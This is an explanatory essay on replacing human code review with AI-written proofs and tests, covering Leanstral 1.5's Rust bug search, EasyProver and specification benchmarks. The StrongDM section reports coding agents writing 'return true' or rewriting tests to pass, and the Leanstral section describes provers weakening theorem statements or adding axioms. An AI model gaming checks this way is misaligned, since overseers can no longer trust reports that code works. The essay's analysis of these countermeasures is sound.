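Reviewers usually first see a change when its author opens a pull request. With autocomplete, the gain had already shrunk to 11% by then, and releases rose by nearly as much, so review can explain almost none of the loss. Some of the early drop may occur only because AI uses more lines to do the same job.

With agents, the gain falls from 65% for pull requests opened to 20% for software releases. Review could account for some of this drop, but so could testing or a fixed release schedule. A team that publishes a new version every month makes twelve releases a year however many changes go into each. Demirer and colleagues did not measure time spent on review, so they can't separate these causes.

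They did fit a model of how a gain fades from one stage to the next. If the input to a stage grows by a factor *A* while people's work at that stage stays the same, its output grows by the factor

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how strongly the output depends on input from the previous stage, and σ measures how easily more of that input can make up for a lack of human work. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. As *A* grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the factor approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Under these assumptions, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by no more than 59%.

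"Human work" in this model includes design decisions and combining separate changes, as well as review. If proofs took over part of review, the other work would still limit output. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is very simplified. It assumes that people don't shift their time to wherever work is piling up.

There may also have been little demand for some of the new software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings for new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the added apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give. In either case, checking the code faster would not have brought those apps more users.

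### The reviewer's tasks

The standard study of what reviewers accomplish predates AI coding tools. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers from 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned minor, low-level logic errors. Reviewers also passed on knowledge, kept the team aware of changes, and suggested better solutions.

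Bacchelli and Bird studied one company, and written comments can't show everything a reviewer learned, but their results fit what happens when AI-written code passes its tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. The reasons included poor code quality and not following the project's standards, although METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these problems. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, advises developers to supply tests and manual checks as evidence that a change works, and to use review for risk, intent and accountability.

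The table below lists these tasks, with examples from an imaginary pull request that adds a "cancel order" button to a web shop.

| Task | What a reviewer might notice or do |
|---|---|
| Finding defects | Pressing the button twice refunds the customer twice |
| Judging whether the change is wanted | Customers had asked to correct their address, not to cancel |
| Assessing the design | The payment system already has refund code that the button could use |
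| Keeping the code readable | The next programmer won't be able to tell what `flag2` means |
| Looking for security risks | Changing a number in the web address cancels a stranger's order |
| Sharing knowledge of the code | A second person can now repair the button when its author is away |
| Taking responsibility | A named person has agreed that the change may go live |

All of these depend on understanding the change, which Bacchelli and Bird identify as the central difficulty of review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

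AI reviewers have also become good at the first task. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs that people had found in established software projects to the pull requests that introduced them. They then gave each pull request to AI agents without mentioning the bug. The best agent identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging, so it would have improved on the original human review in many cases.

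Agents did much worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowing the wider project. The benchmark also contains only bugs that someone eventually found. Yang and colleagues restricted it to bug-finding and left the more subjective parts of review to people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rise in automated review from 19% to 84% may therefore have replaced much of the bug-finding but done less for the other items in the table.

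### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. In February 2026 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, described a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People decide what the software should do and describe situations it must handle. AI agents then write the code, run it and revise it until it performs well enough.

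*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that ordinary tests were not sufficient because agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its faulty code. StrongDM's team turned to scenarios, which are stories of someone using the product from start to finish. They often stored these outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to an outside testing team whose checks the programmers can't see in advance.

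A language model judges the results. The team measures what it calls satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. Agents built working imitations of the outside services the product connects to, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta, so that the team could do thousands of runs an hour.

Like Mistral, StrongDM asks people to state what they want and leaves the checking to machines. Its scenarios are much easier to write than formal specifications, and they exercise the whole running system, but they cover only a sample of what could happen. An access-control product could satisfy its users in 99.9% of runs and still contain one sequence of requests that lets an intruder in, and an attacker would look for it. A proof could rule out any such sequence, provided someone had formally defined who should have access and had modelled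 the outside services correctly. StrongDM's tests also depend on accurate imitations of those services.

Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025, three months after it formed, and saw working demonstrations. The demonstrations show that the method can produce software quickly, but McCarthy's account includes no defect rates or comparison with reviewed code. The method also replaces reviewers' time with spending on AI. McCarthy suggests at least $1,000 a day for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

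Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the models writing the code and the models judging it may share the same blind spots. A proof kernel avoids that problem because it checks each step by fixed rules. The article's other objections would also apply to proved code if nobody read it. When the software fails, it may be unclear who is responsible, and the company may no longer employ anyone who understands the code well enough to fix it.

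## Leanstral 1.5 and the search for bugs in 57 Rust repositories

Mistral's March announcement described agents that would prove their own code correct, but the only program it showed a proof about was a one-line example in a teaching language. In July 2026 the company used a new version of the model, Leanstral 1.5, to look for bugs in 57 real-world repositories written in Rust, a language common in systems software. It found five bugs that nobody had reported on GitHub.

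### Training and benchmark results

Mistral AI lists the original Leanstral as the base of Leanstral 1.5, which has the same size and licence. The training stages were mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mid-training continues a language model's general training on material closer to its future work. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of tasks done well. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. Mistral used an algorithm called CISPO, which caps the weight any single token can have in an update.

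The reinforcement learning took place in two environments. In one, as Mistral AI describes it, the model receives a theorem statement and has to prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until a proof compiles or its budget runs out. In the other, it works in a project folder like a developer, editing files, running commands and querying Lean's language server to see which goals remain. Its tasks there include finishing partial proofs and building the lemmas they need. This work can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the software periodically condenses the history, and the model learns to continue from the condensed version.

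At the end of a repository task, Mistral's version of SafeVerify compares the submission with a list of target theorems. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that an agent with access to proof files may weaken the statement, leave a `sorry` or add an axiom. Training needs a strict check because reinforcement learning would reward any trick that passed, and the model would learn to use it.

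| Benchmark | Material | Leanstral 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | School to olympiad problems | 100% |
| PutnamBench | University competition problems | 587 of 672 |
| FATE-H | Graduate-level abstract algebra | 87% |
| FATE-X | PhD-level abstract algebra | 34% |
| FLTEval | Pull requests from the Fermat project | 28.9 with one attempt, 43.2 with eight |

The PutnamBench run cost about $4 a problem. Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved seven fewer, cost at least $300 a problem. Some more expensive systems already ranked higher in July. By 25 August, Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover had solved all 672 problems at an average of about $74 each, and Amazon's EasyProver solved 669 in October.

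Mistral also varied the number of tokens Leanstral 1.5 could use on each attempt. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 44 PutnamBench problems at 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 at 200,000, 493 at one million and 587 at four million. In the March FLTEval tests, giving the original Leanstral more attempts soon stopped helping. Longer attempts helped Leanstral 1.5 much more, although the two results come from different benchmarks.

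### How Aeneas represents a Rust program

Lean can't reason about Rust code directly, so Mistral used Aeneas to translate it. Aeneas relies on Rust's strict memory rules, under which the compiler stops other parts of a program from using a piece of data while one part can change it. A Rust function that changes a list in place can therefore become a Lean function that takes the old list and returns a new one, because the difference can't affect any other code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how Charon first extracts a simplified form of the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas then turns that into Lean.

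Real programs can also crash or run forever, while an ordinary Lean function always returns a value. Aeneas handles this by making failure one of the values. Each translated function returns a `Result`, which in slightly simplified form is:

```lean
inductive Result (α : Type) where
  | ok (value : α)
  | fail (error : Error)
  | div
```

A run that finishes normally returns `ok` with the answer inside. `fail` means a panic, Rust's term for stopping on an error, and covers arithmetic overflow, division by zero and reading past the end of a list. `div`, short for divergence, means the run never ends.

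This captures the difference between `double` and its 64-bit version. If a Rust function doubles an unsigned 64-bit number, its translation returns `ok` only for inputs below 2^63 and `fail` for the rest. Anyone who tries to prove that it always returns twice its input will be unable to, and must either add a condition on the input or change the code.

A theorem that a function returns `ok` with the right answer for every input also rules out panics and endless loops. Other theorems, like `plus2_spec`, cover only the runs that return a value. Klaus and colleagues give an example from Plonky3, a cryptographic library, which they translated with a similar tool called Hax. The theorem states that if a function returns a number, that number doesn't exceed a set maximum, so a version of the function that always panicked would satisfy it.

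Aeneas belongs to the trusted computing base of any correctness proof that uses it. Differential testing can find translation errors by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Ganguly and colleagues did this with AI-written Rust solutions to 2,356 programming problems. For 2,045 problems, every stage worked and the Lean version gave the same outputs as the Rust version on the reference inputs. The other 311 failed at some stage, which could be as early as the Rust program's own tests.

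Those programs were small and self-contained, and the team had excluded features such as hash tables and closures. Ordinary repositories are full of such features, and some contain `unsafe` Rust, where programmers switch off part of the compiler's memory checking. Klaus and colleagues' pipeline doesn't cover `unsafe` code. When their tools could not translate a function, they sometimes rewrote it in a form the tools accepted, so the proof applied to the rewritten version. Mistral does not report how much of the code in the 57 repositories Aeneas translated.

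### The search

For each repository, the pipeline followed the same steps:

1. Aeneas translated Rust code into Lean.
2. Leanstral read the code, inferred what its author had intended, and wrote properties that correct code should have.
3. Leanstral made up to four attempts to prove each property.
4. If all four failed, it made up to four attempts to prove the property's negation.

The last step matters because a failure to prove a property may mean only that the model wasn't good enough, while a proof of the negation shows that the property is false. Most properties have the form "for every input, the function does such and such", so the negation is that for at least one input it does not, and proving this usually means naming the input. If Leanstral could prove neither the property nor its negation, it remained unknown whether the property held.

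Mistral AI reports these results:

| Finding | Number | Share of flagged properties |
|---|---|---|
| Properties flagged as violated | 47 | 100% |
| Pointed to genuine bugs | 11 | 23% |
| Previously unreported bugs | 5 | 11% |
| Flagged, but not counted as genuine bugs | 36 | 77% |

So fewer than one in four alarms was true. Mistral doesn't explain what the other 36 were, who sorted the alarms, or whether the repositories' maintainers agreed about the 11. It also doesn't say how many properties Leanstral wrote, proved, or could not decide. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the repositories with no alarms were sound or Leanstral had checked little of their code.

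### False alarms with valid proofs

If the kernel accepted each of the 47 negations, then barring a soundness bug, the translated code really does violate all 47 properties. The false alarms must come from somewhere other than the proofs. The most likely source is the second step, in which the model had to guess what the code was for. Consider a function that works out a percentage:

```rust
fn percent(part: u64, whole: u64) -> u64 {
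    part * 100 / whole
}
```

A model might reasonably state the property that this function returns an answer for every pair of numbers. Lean could prove this false in two ways. If `whole` is 0, the function divides by zero. If `part` is above about 1.8 × 10^17, multiplying it by 100 overflows.

Suppose the function belongs to a backup program that shows what share of a folder it has copied. The program checks for empty folders before it calls `percent`, and nobody will use it to copy 184 petabytes. Neither input can then occur in practice, and the author would rightly close the report. If the same function is part of a public library, any program may call it with a zero, and the crash could be a bug. The theorem is the same in both cases, so whether it reveals a bug depends on how other code uses the function and what its author promised. The kernel has no information about either.

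The model can also infer the intended behaviour incorrectly. Rounding halves to the nearest even number is common in finance, so an accounting function that rounds 2.5 to 2 and 3.5 to 4 may be correct, though it looks faulty to anyone who expects halves to round up. The model may also infer the behaviour correctly but state it wrongly in Lean.

Leanstral 1.5 is prone to this last kind of mistake, at least in mathematics. *AIProver* (2026) tested it on 771 theorems from research papers and a textbook. The model was given each theorem in ordinary mathematical prose and had to write both the statement and the proof in Lean. In an agent based on Mistral Vibe, with four attempts per theorem, it produced a file that compiled for 57.6% of them. A panel of AI judges found that its statement matched the original in only 19.8%. Properties of short functions are usually simpler than research theorems,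 so this figure doesn't predict the error rate in Mistral's search.

Guessing the purpose from the code also makes the model miss bugs. If a shop means to give a 15% discount but the programmer typed 10, a model that reads only the code will probably conclude that the discount should be 10%, then write that down as the property and prove it. Mistral's method works much better for overflows and other crashes, because hardly anyone wants a function to crash, so the model doesn't need to know what the function is for.

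### The overflow in `varinteger`

The one bug that Mistral describes is of this kind. It is in datrs' *varinteger*, a small library that stores integers in as few bytes as possible. Small numbers take one byte and larger ones take more. Negative numbers need special treatment, because computers normally store −1 as a pattern of all ones, which looks like an enormous number and would take up the maximum space. Zigzag encoding avoids this by alternating between positive and negative numbers as it counts up:

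| Encoded number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 2^64 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded number | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | … | −2^63 |

To decode an even number, a program halves it. To decode an odd number, it adds one, halves the result and changes the sign. For example, 3 becomes 4, then 2, then −2.

The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, which is odd. Adding one gives 2^64, which doesn't fit. By default, a debug build, the version programmers use during development, checks for overflow and panics. A release build, the faster version that users receive, skips the check, and the sum wraps round to 0. The usual decoding formula then halves and negates the sum, so the program returns 0 instead of −9,223,372,036,854,775,808.

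Some programs use that number, the smallest possible integer, to mark a missing value. In those programs, the bug would silently turn "no data" into zero.

In the translated version, the addition returns `fail` for this one input. Mistral has not published the property that exposed the bug, but a simple one would be enough:

```lean
∀ v : U64, ∃ r : I64, sign v = ok r
```

This states that the decoding function, `sign`, returns a value for every 64-bit input. The largest input is a counterexample. Aeneas treats overflow as the debug build does, so the counterexample shows that this build crashes. Showing that the release build returns 0 takes a separate calculation.

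Mistral AI writes that testing and fuzzing would typically miss this case. Uniformly random tests would almost certainly miss it, since only one input in 1.8 × 10^19 triggers it. But programmers often test the largest and smallest values, and many fuzzers try them too. Another Rust library, `bytes_varint`, whose source code is on docs.rs, handles this input separately and tests it for four sizes of integer, so its author had evidently thought of the problem without a proof assistant. Mistral did not report running a fuzzer on `varinteger`.

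Once the input is known, any programmer can confirm the bug without the proof by running the function on 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and watching it crash. This doesn't require trusting Aeneas, Lean or Mistral, so searching for bugs demands less trust in the tools than proving code correct. A translation mistake in a bug search would produce a false alarm that a single test run exposes, but in a correctness proof it could hide a real fault.

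This bug probably has limited consequences. The *varinteger* library is 94 lines long and was last released in July 2018, according to lib.rs, an index of Rust packages. The index also lists about 2,000 downloads a month and 13 packages that use the library, most of them indirectly.

### Proving the running time of an AVL tree

Mistral's other case study was a proof that an implementation of an AVL tree is fast. An AVL tree keeps items in sorted order by branching at each item, with smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other. To find an item, a program starts at the top and follows one branch at each level, so the time depends on the height of the tree. If items arrive in sorted order, a careless implementation produces a single long chain, and finding one item among a million can take up to a million steps. An AVL tree prevents this by rearranging itself whenever one side of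 a branch becomes more than one level taller than the other.

The code that Leanstral worked on used a structure called `TimeM`, which counts steps alongside the computation so that theorems can be proved about running time. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral proved that insertion takes at most 48 steps per level of the tree, plus a constant. It then proved that the tree's height grows only logarithmically with the number of items. Together these results show that insertion takes logarithmic time, written O(log *n*), and Leanstral proved the same for deletion.

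An AVL tree with a million items can have at most 28 levels, so an insertion takes at most 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps, plus the constant. Doubling the number of items adds at most two levels, or 96 steps. The theorem covers trees of every size and shape, whereas measurements on a few trees might suggest the same pattern but miss the slowest case.

The proof had to follow the tree's recursive structure and deal separately with each way of rebalancing it. Leanstral used 2.7 million tokens, and the software compacted the model's history 22 times. Any mistakes the model made after losing detail from its history could only slow it down, because the kernel checks the finished proof, so nobody has to read the 2.7 million tokens. This example comes closer than any of Mistral's others to the saving the company promised in March.

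Somebody still has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it. A step in `TimeM` is whatever the instrumented code counts as one. If the count leaves out a time-consuming operation, the theorem remains true but the program may be slow. The number of steps also doesn't determine the running time in seconds, which depends on the processor and the tree's layout in memory. The limit on steps is a weak specification too, since an insertion that discarded the new item would also satisfy it.

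### Deciding what to do with an alarm

The Rust search produced 47 findings for people to judge. If each took half an hour, reviewing them all would take about 23 hours, or roughly two hours for each genuine bug and five for each new one. Many teams would spend that long to find a serious flaw in a cryptographic library, but they might not for an overflow in a package that has had no release since 2018. Mistral does not say how much time its own staff spent.

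A general-purpose AI reviewer, like those that Yang and colleagues tested, might have found the same bugs for less money, though it wouldn't have backed its alarms with proofs. Mistral didn't run such a reviewer on the 57 repositories, so its results can't show how much the proofs added.

After someone confirms a bug, a maintainer has to decide how to fix it. The obvious fix for `varinteger` is to return the correct negative number, as `bytes_varint` does. The backup program's author might prefer to leave `percent` alone and add a comment about empty folders. Someone has to read the report and any proposed fix, so in the short run a successful search gives maintainers more to review.

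Klaus and colleagues divided the work differently when they verified cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. People wrote the specifications or took them from a library of mathematical definitions, and they also had to find the facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. AI provers handled some of the proofs and completed two of the project's theorems on their own. Having people supply the specifications avoids the guessing that probably caused many of Mistral's false alarms, but it takes expert time for each function.

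A team could skip reading a function only if Leanstral's proofs covered what a reviewer would have checked. Mistral published a count of the properties that failed but not of those that held, and it doesn't say whether anyone read the ones that held to see if they were worth proving.

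## Whether AI can write the specification as well as the proof

Leanstral 1.5 had to guess what a Rust function was for before it could prove anything about it. In October 2026, researchers at Amazon used one agent to write properties and another to prove them. Their prover, EasyProver, settles nearly every statement in the standard benchmarks. If AI can prove almost any true statement, the case for replacing human review depends on whether it can also write properties worth proving.

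### How EasyProver searches

Ganguly and colleagues built EasyProver around Anthropic's Fable 5, a general-purpose model, without training it further. An agent starts with a Lean file in which it can change only the proof, not the theorem statement. It can launch other agents to try a different strategy or prove a helper lemma, and those agents can launch more. Each new agent gets its own copy of the project and an empty history. It may spend dozens of steps on a lemma but returns only the lemma, so its failed attempts don't fill the first agent's context. The first agent reads each result as it arrives and decides which approaches to continue. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

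Agents also try several tactics for the same goal in parallel, instead of running one, reading the error and running the next. If one works, the software returns it and discards the output of the others. In one example, the agent received about 30 tokens instead of about 30,000.

The search ends when a proof passes comparator, which runs separately from the agents. An agent may also prove the negation of the statement, as in Mistral's search.

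| Benchmark | Material | EasyProver's result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | University competition problems | 669 of 672 proved |
| NTP4VC | Statements from existing software-verification projects | 588 proved and 9 disproved, of 600 |
| VERINA | Small Lean programs with specifications | All 189 proved or disproved |
| AlgoVeri | Classical algorithms | All 77 proved or disproved |

In NTP4VC's original study, the best prover scored 3%. Ganguly and colleagues did not run Fable 5 without their search system, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the system and how much from the model. Lwin's results with Opus 5, which solved 100 software theorems without special proof tools, suggest that a good part of it comes from the model.

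### The properties that AI wrote for AEGIS

Since EasyProver had almost exhausted the existing benchmarks, the team built a pipeline called AEGIS to produce harder tasks:

1. An AI agent writes a Rust solution to an exercise from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews.
2. Aeneas translates the solution into Lean, and the pipeline compares the two versions on test inputs.
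3. A second agent reads the exercise and the translated program, then writes a theorem about the program. The team requests some properties that should hold and others that should fail, such as a claim with a limit that is off by one.
4. EasyProver tries to prove the theorem or its negation.

The last step also tests the agent that wrote the property. If EasyProver disproves a property that should hold, either that agent made a mistake or the program has a bug. For the 2,045 programs whose two versions agreed, the pipeline produced 11,533 properties. The team drew a sample of 2,000 properties and gave EasyProver 30 minutes for each:

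| Outcome | Properties |
|---|---|
| Proved | 1,054 |
| Disproved | 0 |
| Unresolved | 943 |
| Not attempted | 3 |

The zero follows from the other figures and is a poor measure of how often the agent misjudged a program. Before drawing the sample, the team removed every property that was supposed to fail and every property already refuted by Plausible, a tool that searches for counterexamples by trying concrete inputs. The number of properties that Plausible refuted would be a better guide to the agent's mistakes, but the published results do not include it. Some of the 943 unresolved properties may also be false.

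EasyProver proved 66.7% of the program properties for easy exercises and 37.6% for hard ones. Many of the difficulties come from the Lean code translated from Rust. For example, an ordinary merge sort grows from 66 lines in Rust to 328 lines with eight loops in Lean, and a proof has to show that every loop ends, every list position the program accesses exists and no addition overflows. EasyProver ran out of time on a theorem stating only that this program returns a result.

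Some of the theorems the agent proved are also weak. One concerns a program that sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The agent's theorem states only that the program finishes and returns a list as long as its input. A program that returned its input unsorted would also satisfy this, yet the proof added 307 lines. Other theorems in the sample state exactly what the program should compute, and the 52.7% success rate counts both kinds equally.

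The merge-sort theorem is weak because, according to the comment above it, the property was read from the structure of the code, "deliberately ignoring what the function is meant to compute". Like the properties in Mistral's search, a property obtained this way can reveal crashes, but *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that specifications extracted from code may inherit its bugs. This matters little for AEGIS, whose purpose is to give provers difficult work, but it would matter a great deal to a company that saw "proved" beside a sorting function and didn't check what had been proved.

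### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification says that the output must be in ascending order. The following function meets it:

```lean
def mySort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  unfold mySort
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem is that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which cannot be out of order. The proof has no gaps and uses no extra axioms.

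The first repairs that come to mind still let wrong answers through. For the input [2, 1, 1], the right output is [1, 1, 2]:

| The output must be in ascending order and | A wrong output that meets this |
|---|---|
| (nothing else) | [] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| have the same length and contain the same values | [1, 2, 2] |
| be a rearrangement of the input | None |

A rearrangement contains each value exactly as often as the input does. This relation is `List.Perm` in Lean's library, and adding `(mySort xs).Perm xs` to the theorem makes it false, because an empty list is not a rearrangement of [2, 1, 1]. For numbers, the two conditions together allow only one output. If the function instead sorted customer orders by date, two orders from the same day could still swap places, which is a mistake only if the team wants them kept in their original sequence.

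A proof would not have warned the team about the first version. If the function had sorted correctly, the proof would still have succeeded, because a correctly sorted list is in ascending order. Let *I* be the set of input–output pairs that the team intends to allow, and *S* the set that its specification allows. The specification is too weak if *S* contains all of *I* and other pairs as well. Every pair that a correct program produces is in *I*, and therefore in *S*, so the theorem is true. Its negation is false, so trying to prove the negation reveals nothing either. The kernel checks the program only against *S*, so it cannot detect that *S* differs from *I*.

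A specification that is too strong leaves out part of *I*. A correct program can then violate it, and the failed proof gives somebody a reason to recheck the specification. Proving therefore tends to expose specifications that are too strong but not ones that are too weak.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays. The correction changed one symbol, so that "if an element is in the result, it is in both arrays" became "an element is in the result exactly when it is in both arrays".

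### Benchmarks that grade specifications

Most specifications of a function have a precondition, which specifies the inputs the function has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of its output. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of an AI-written specification in which both are wrong. The function changes the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it would allow a function that turned "a" into "Q". A verification tool accepted the program.

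The share of specifications that pass verification is a poor measure of their quality, because a specification can pass without requiring anything of the code's result. *Path2Spec* (2026) reran an earlier tool that used the much older model GPT-3.5 and found that a large fraction of its verified specifications had no postcondition or only the postcondition "true".

Better benchmarks compare each specification with examples or with a human-written reference. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks, each with a description, a program, a specification and tests. One task is to remove the item at position *k* from a list. The precondition is that position *k* exists. The postcondition has three clauses: the list becomes one item shorter, the items before *k* stay the same, and the later ones move up by one. Counting from 0, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4,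 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The tests also include three wrong outputs, [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4], each of which violates a different clause. A specification written by a model must accept the right output and reject the wrong ones.

When the benchmark appeared, models were worse at proofs than at specifications. The best general model of 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt but completed 4.9% of the proofs. By October 2026, EasyProver had settled every proof task, while progress on specifications was much slower. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty et al., 2026) tested several 2026 models on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 wrote correct specifications for 59.3% of them in one attempt, and for 65.6% when another model first asked questions about the task.

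These figures overstate the difference between the two skills. EasyProver could use hundreds of agents on a proof, whereas the models in the other test had one attempt at each specification. Some attempts failed because the specification did not compile, an error that an agent with access to Lean would usually fix. But extra attempts help less with specifications than with proofs, because no program can check whether a specification matches what somebody wanted.

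*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harder problems and more help. The agents wrote specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and could revise them using feedback from Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Codeforces contestants can try to "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it. The researchers collected these inputs and the wrong outputs they caused, then tested every specification on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. All three models date from early 2026 or before.

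GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the researchers had tested its specifications only on examples they should accept. For nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted all of those examples but also accepted at least one it should have rejected. The model could usually solve the problems it specified incorrectly. The researchers had its Python solutions for 187 of them, and 153 were correct.

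### Errors in the references themselves

*CLEVER*, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks from 2025, uses a stricter test. A model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one task from start to finish.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents work through the whole CLEVER benchmark and report anything that looked wrong. The agents found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted all of them.

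Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. A common mistake was to write "and" where the meaning was "if … then". For example, the correct way to specify that every item in a list is positive is "for every number *x*, if *x* is in the list, then *x* is positive". With "and", the specification means that every number is in the list and is positive, which is false for any list. Another 21 specifications misinterpreted the English description.

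Sosso and colleagues also had agents try to prove programs correct against the faulty specifications, which exposed only about half of the errors. In most of the other cases, the agents completed the proof. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 34 faulty specifications, and Lean accepted each proof.

Over three rounds, Claude wrote specifications that the audit judged defensible for 159 of the 161 tasks, but it could match the hidden specification in only 67. In 13 tasks, the description was ambiguous and Claude read it differently from the benchmark's author. Claude itself judged the 159 defensible, although the researchers inspected its work. Even allowing for that, a current agent appears to specify small, well-known functions at least as reliably as the people who wrote the benchmark.

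That is encouraging for Mistral's vision, but it also makes progress towards it harder to measure, because half of the answers in a carefully made test were wrong. CLEVER's equivalence proofs also have a gap, because the benchmark counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one. Claude passed two tasks this way.

### Whether people notice a wrong specification

If both people and models write faulty specifications, somebody has to catch the faults. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written postcondition, and asked whether the postcondition described the function correctly. Each incorrect postcondition would have rejected at least one correct output. For example, one plausible-looking postcondition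 for a function that returns the elements two lists share failed whenever the first list contained a shared element twice.

The programmers recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They were somewhat better at noticing when a postcondition was too weak. Their ratings of how fully a postcondition described the function rose with the number of bugs it could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18.

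Many tools add plain-English comments to help the reader. In this experiment, such comments made no difference overall. Inaccurate comments about the postcondition led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and they made the programmers more confident than having no comment.

In an earlier experiment that tested weak specifications more directly, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people about formal rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some permitted plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average. When the rules permitted a losing plan, as a weak specification does, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods scored higher but also tended to be overconfident. Presenting the rules as English text or as a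 decision tree was not significantly better than showing the bare formulas.

Neither experiment used Lean, and the participants judged many unfamiliar specifications in a short time. An engineer who has worked on a payment system for years would probably notice more in its specification. The results still weaken an assumption behind Mistral's argument, that a person can safely read the specification instead of the code. A specification is often shorter than the program, but a reader can overlook a missing condition even in a short one.

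### Using a simple program as the specification

One remedy is to use a simple program as the specification instead of a list of conditions. De Moura's three-line tree function served as the specification for a faster version. For sorting, the specification could be insertion sort, a slow method that takes each number in turn and puts it in its place among those already sorted. The theorem would state that the fast function returns the same list as insertion sort for every input. `mySort` would fail on [2, 1, 1], which insertion sort turns into [1, 1, 2]. Nobody has to remember to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, because insertion sort determines the whole output.

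Using a simple program as the specification prevents omissions in the output but not misunderstandings. If the program's author sorted in descending order by mistake, the fast version would have to do the same. The simple program can also be too strict. It always puts two orders from the same day in a particular sequence, so a fast version that reverses them would fail the proof even if customers don't care which comes first.

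Benchmarks mostly avoid using reference programs as specifications because a model could copy the specification and submit it as the program. Ye and colleagues wrote their specifications to prevent this, and *CLEVER* (2025) uses statements that Lean cannot evaluate by computation alone. Results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do where a reference program is the natural choice.

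### Running examples against the specification

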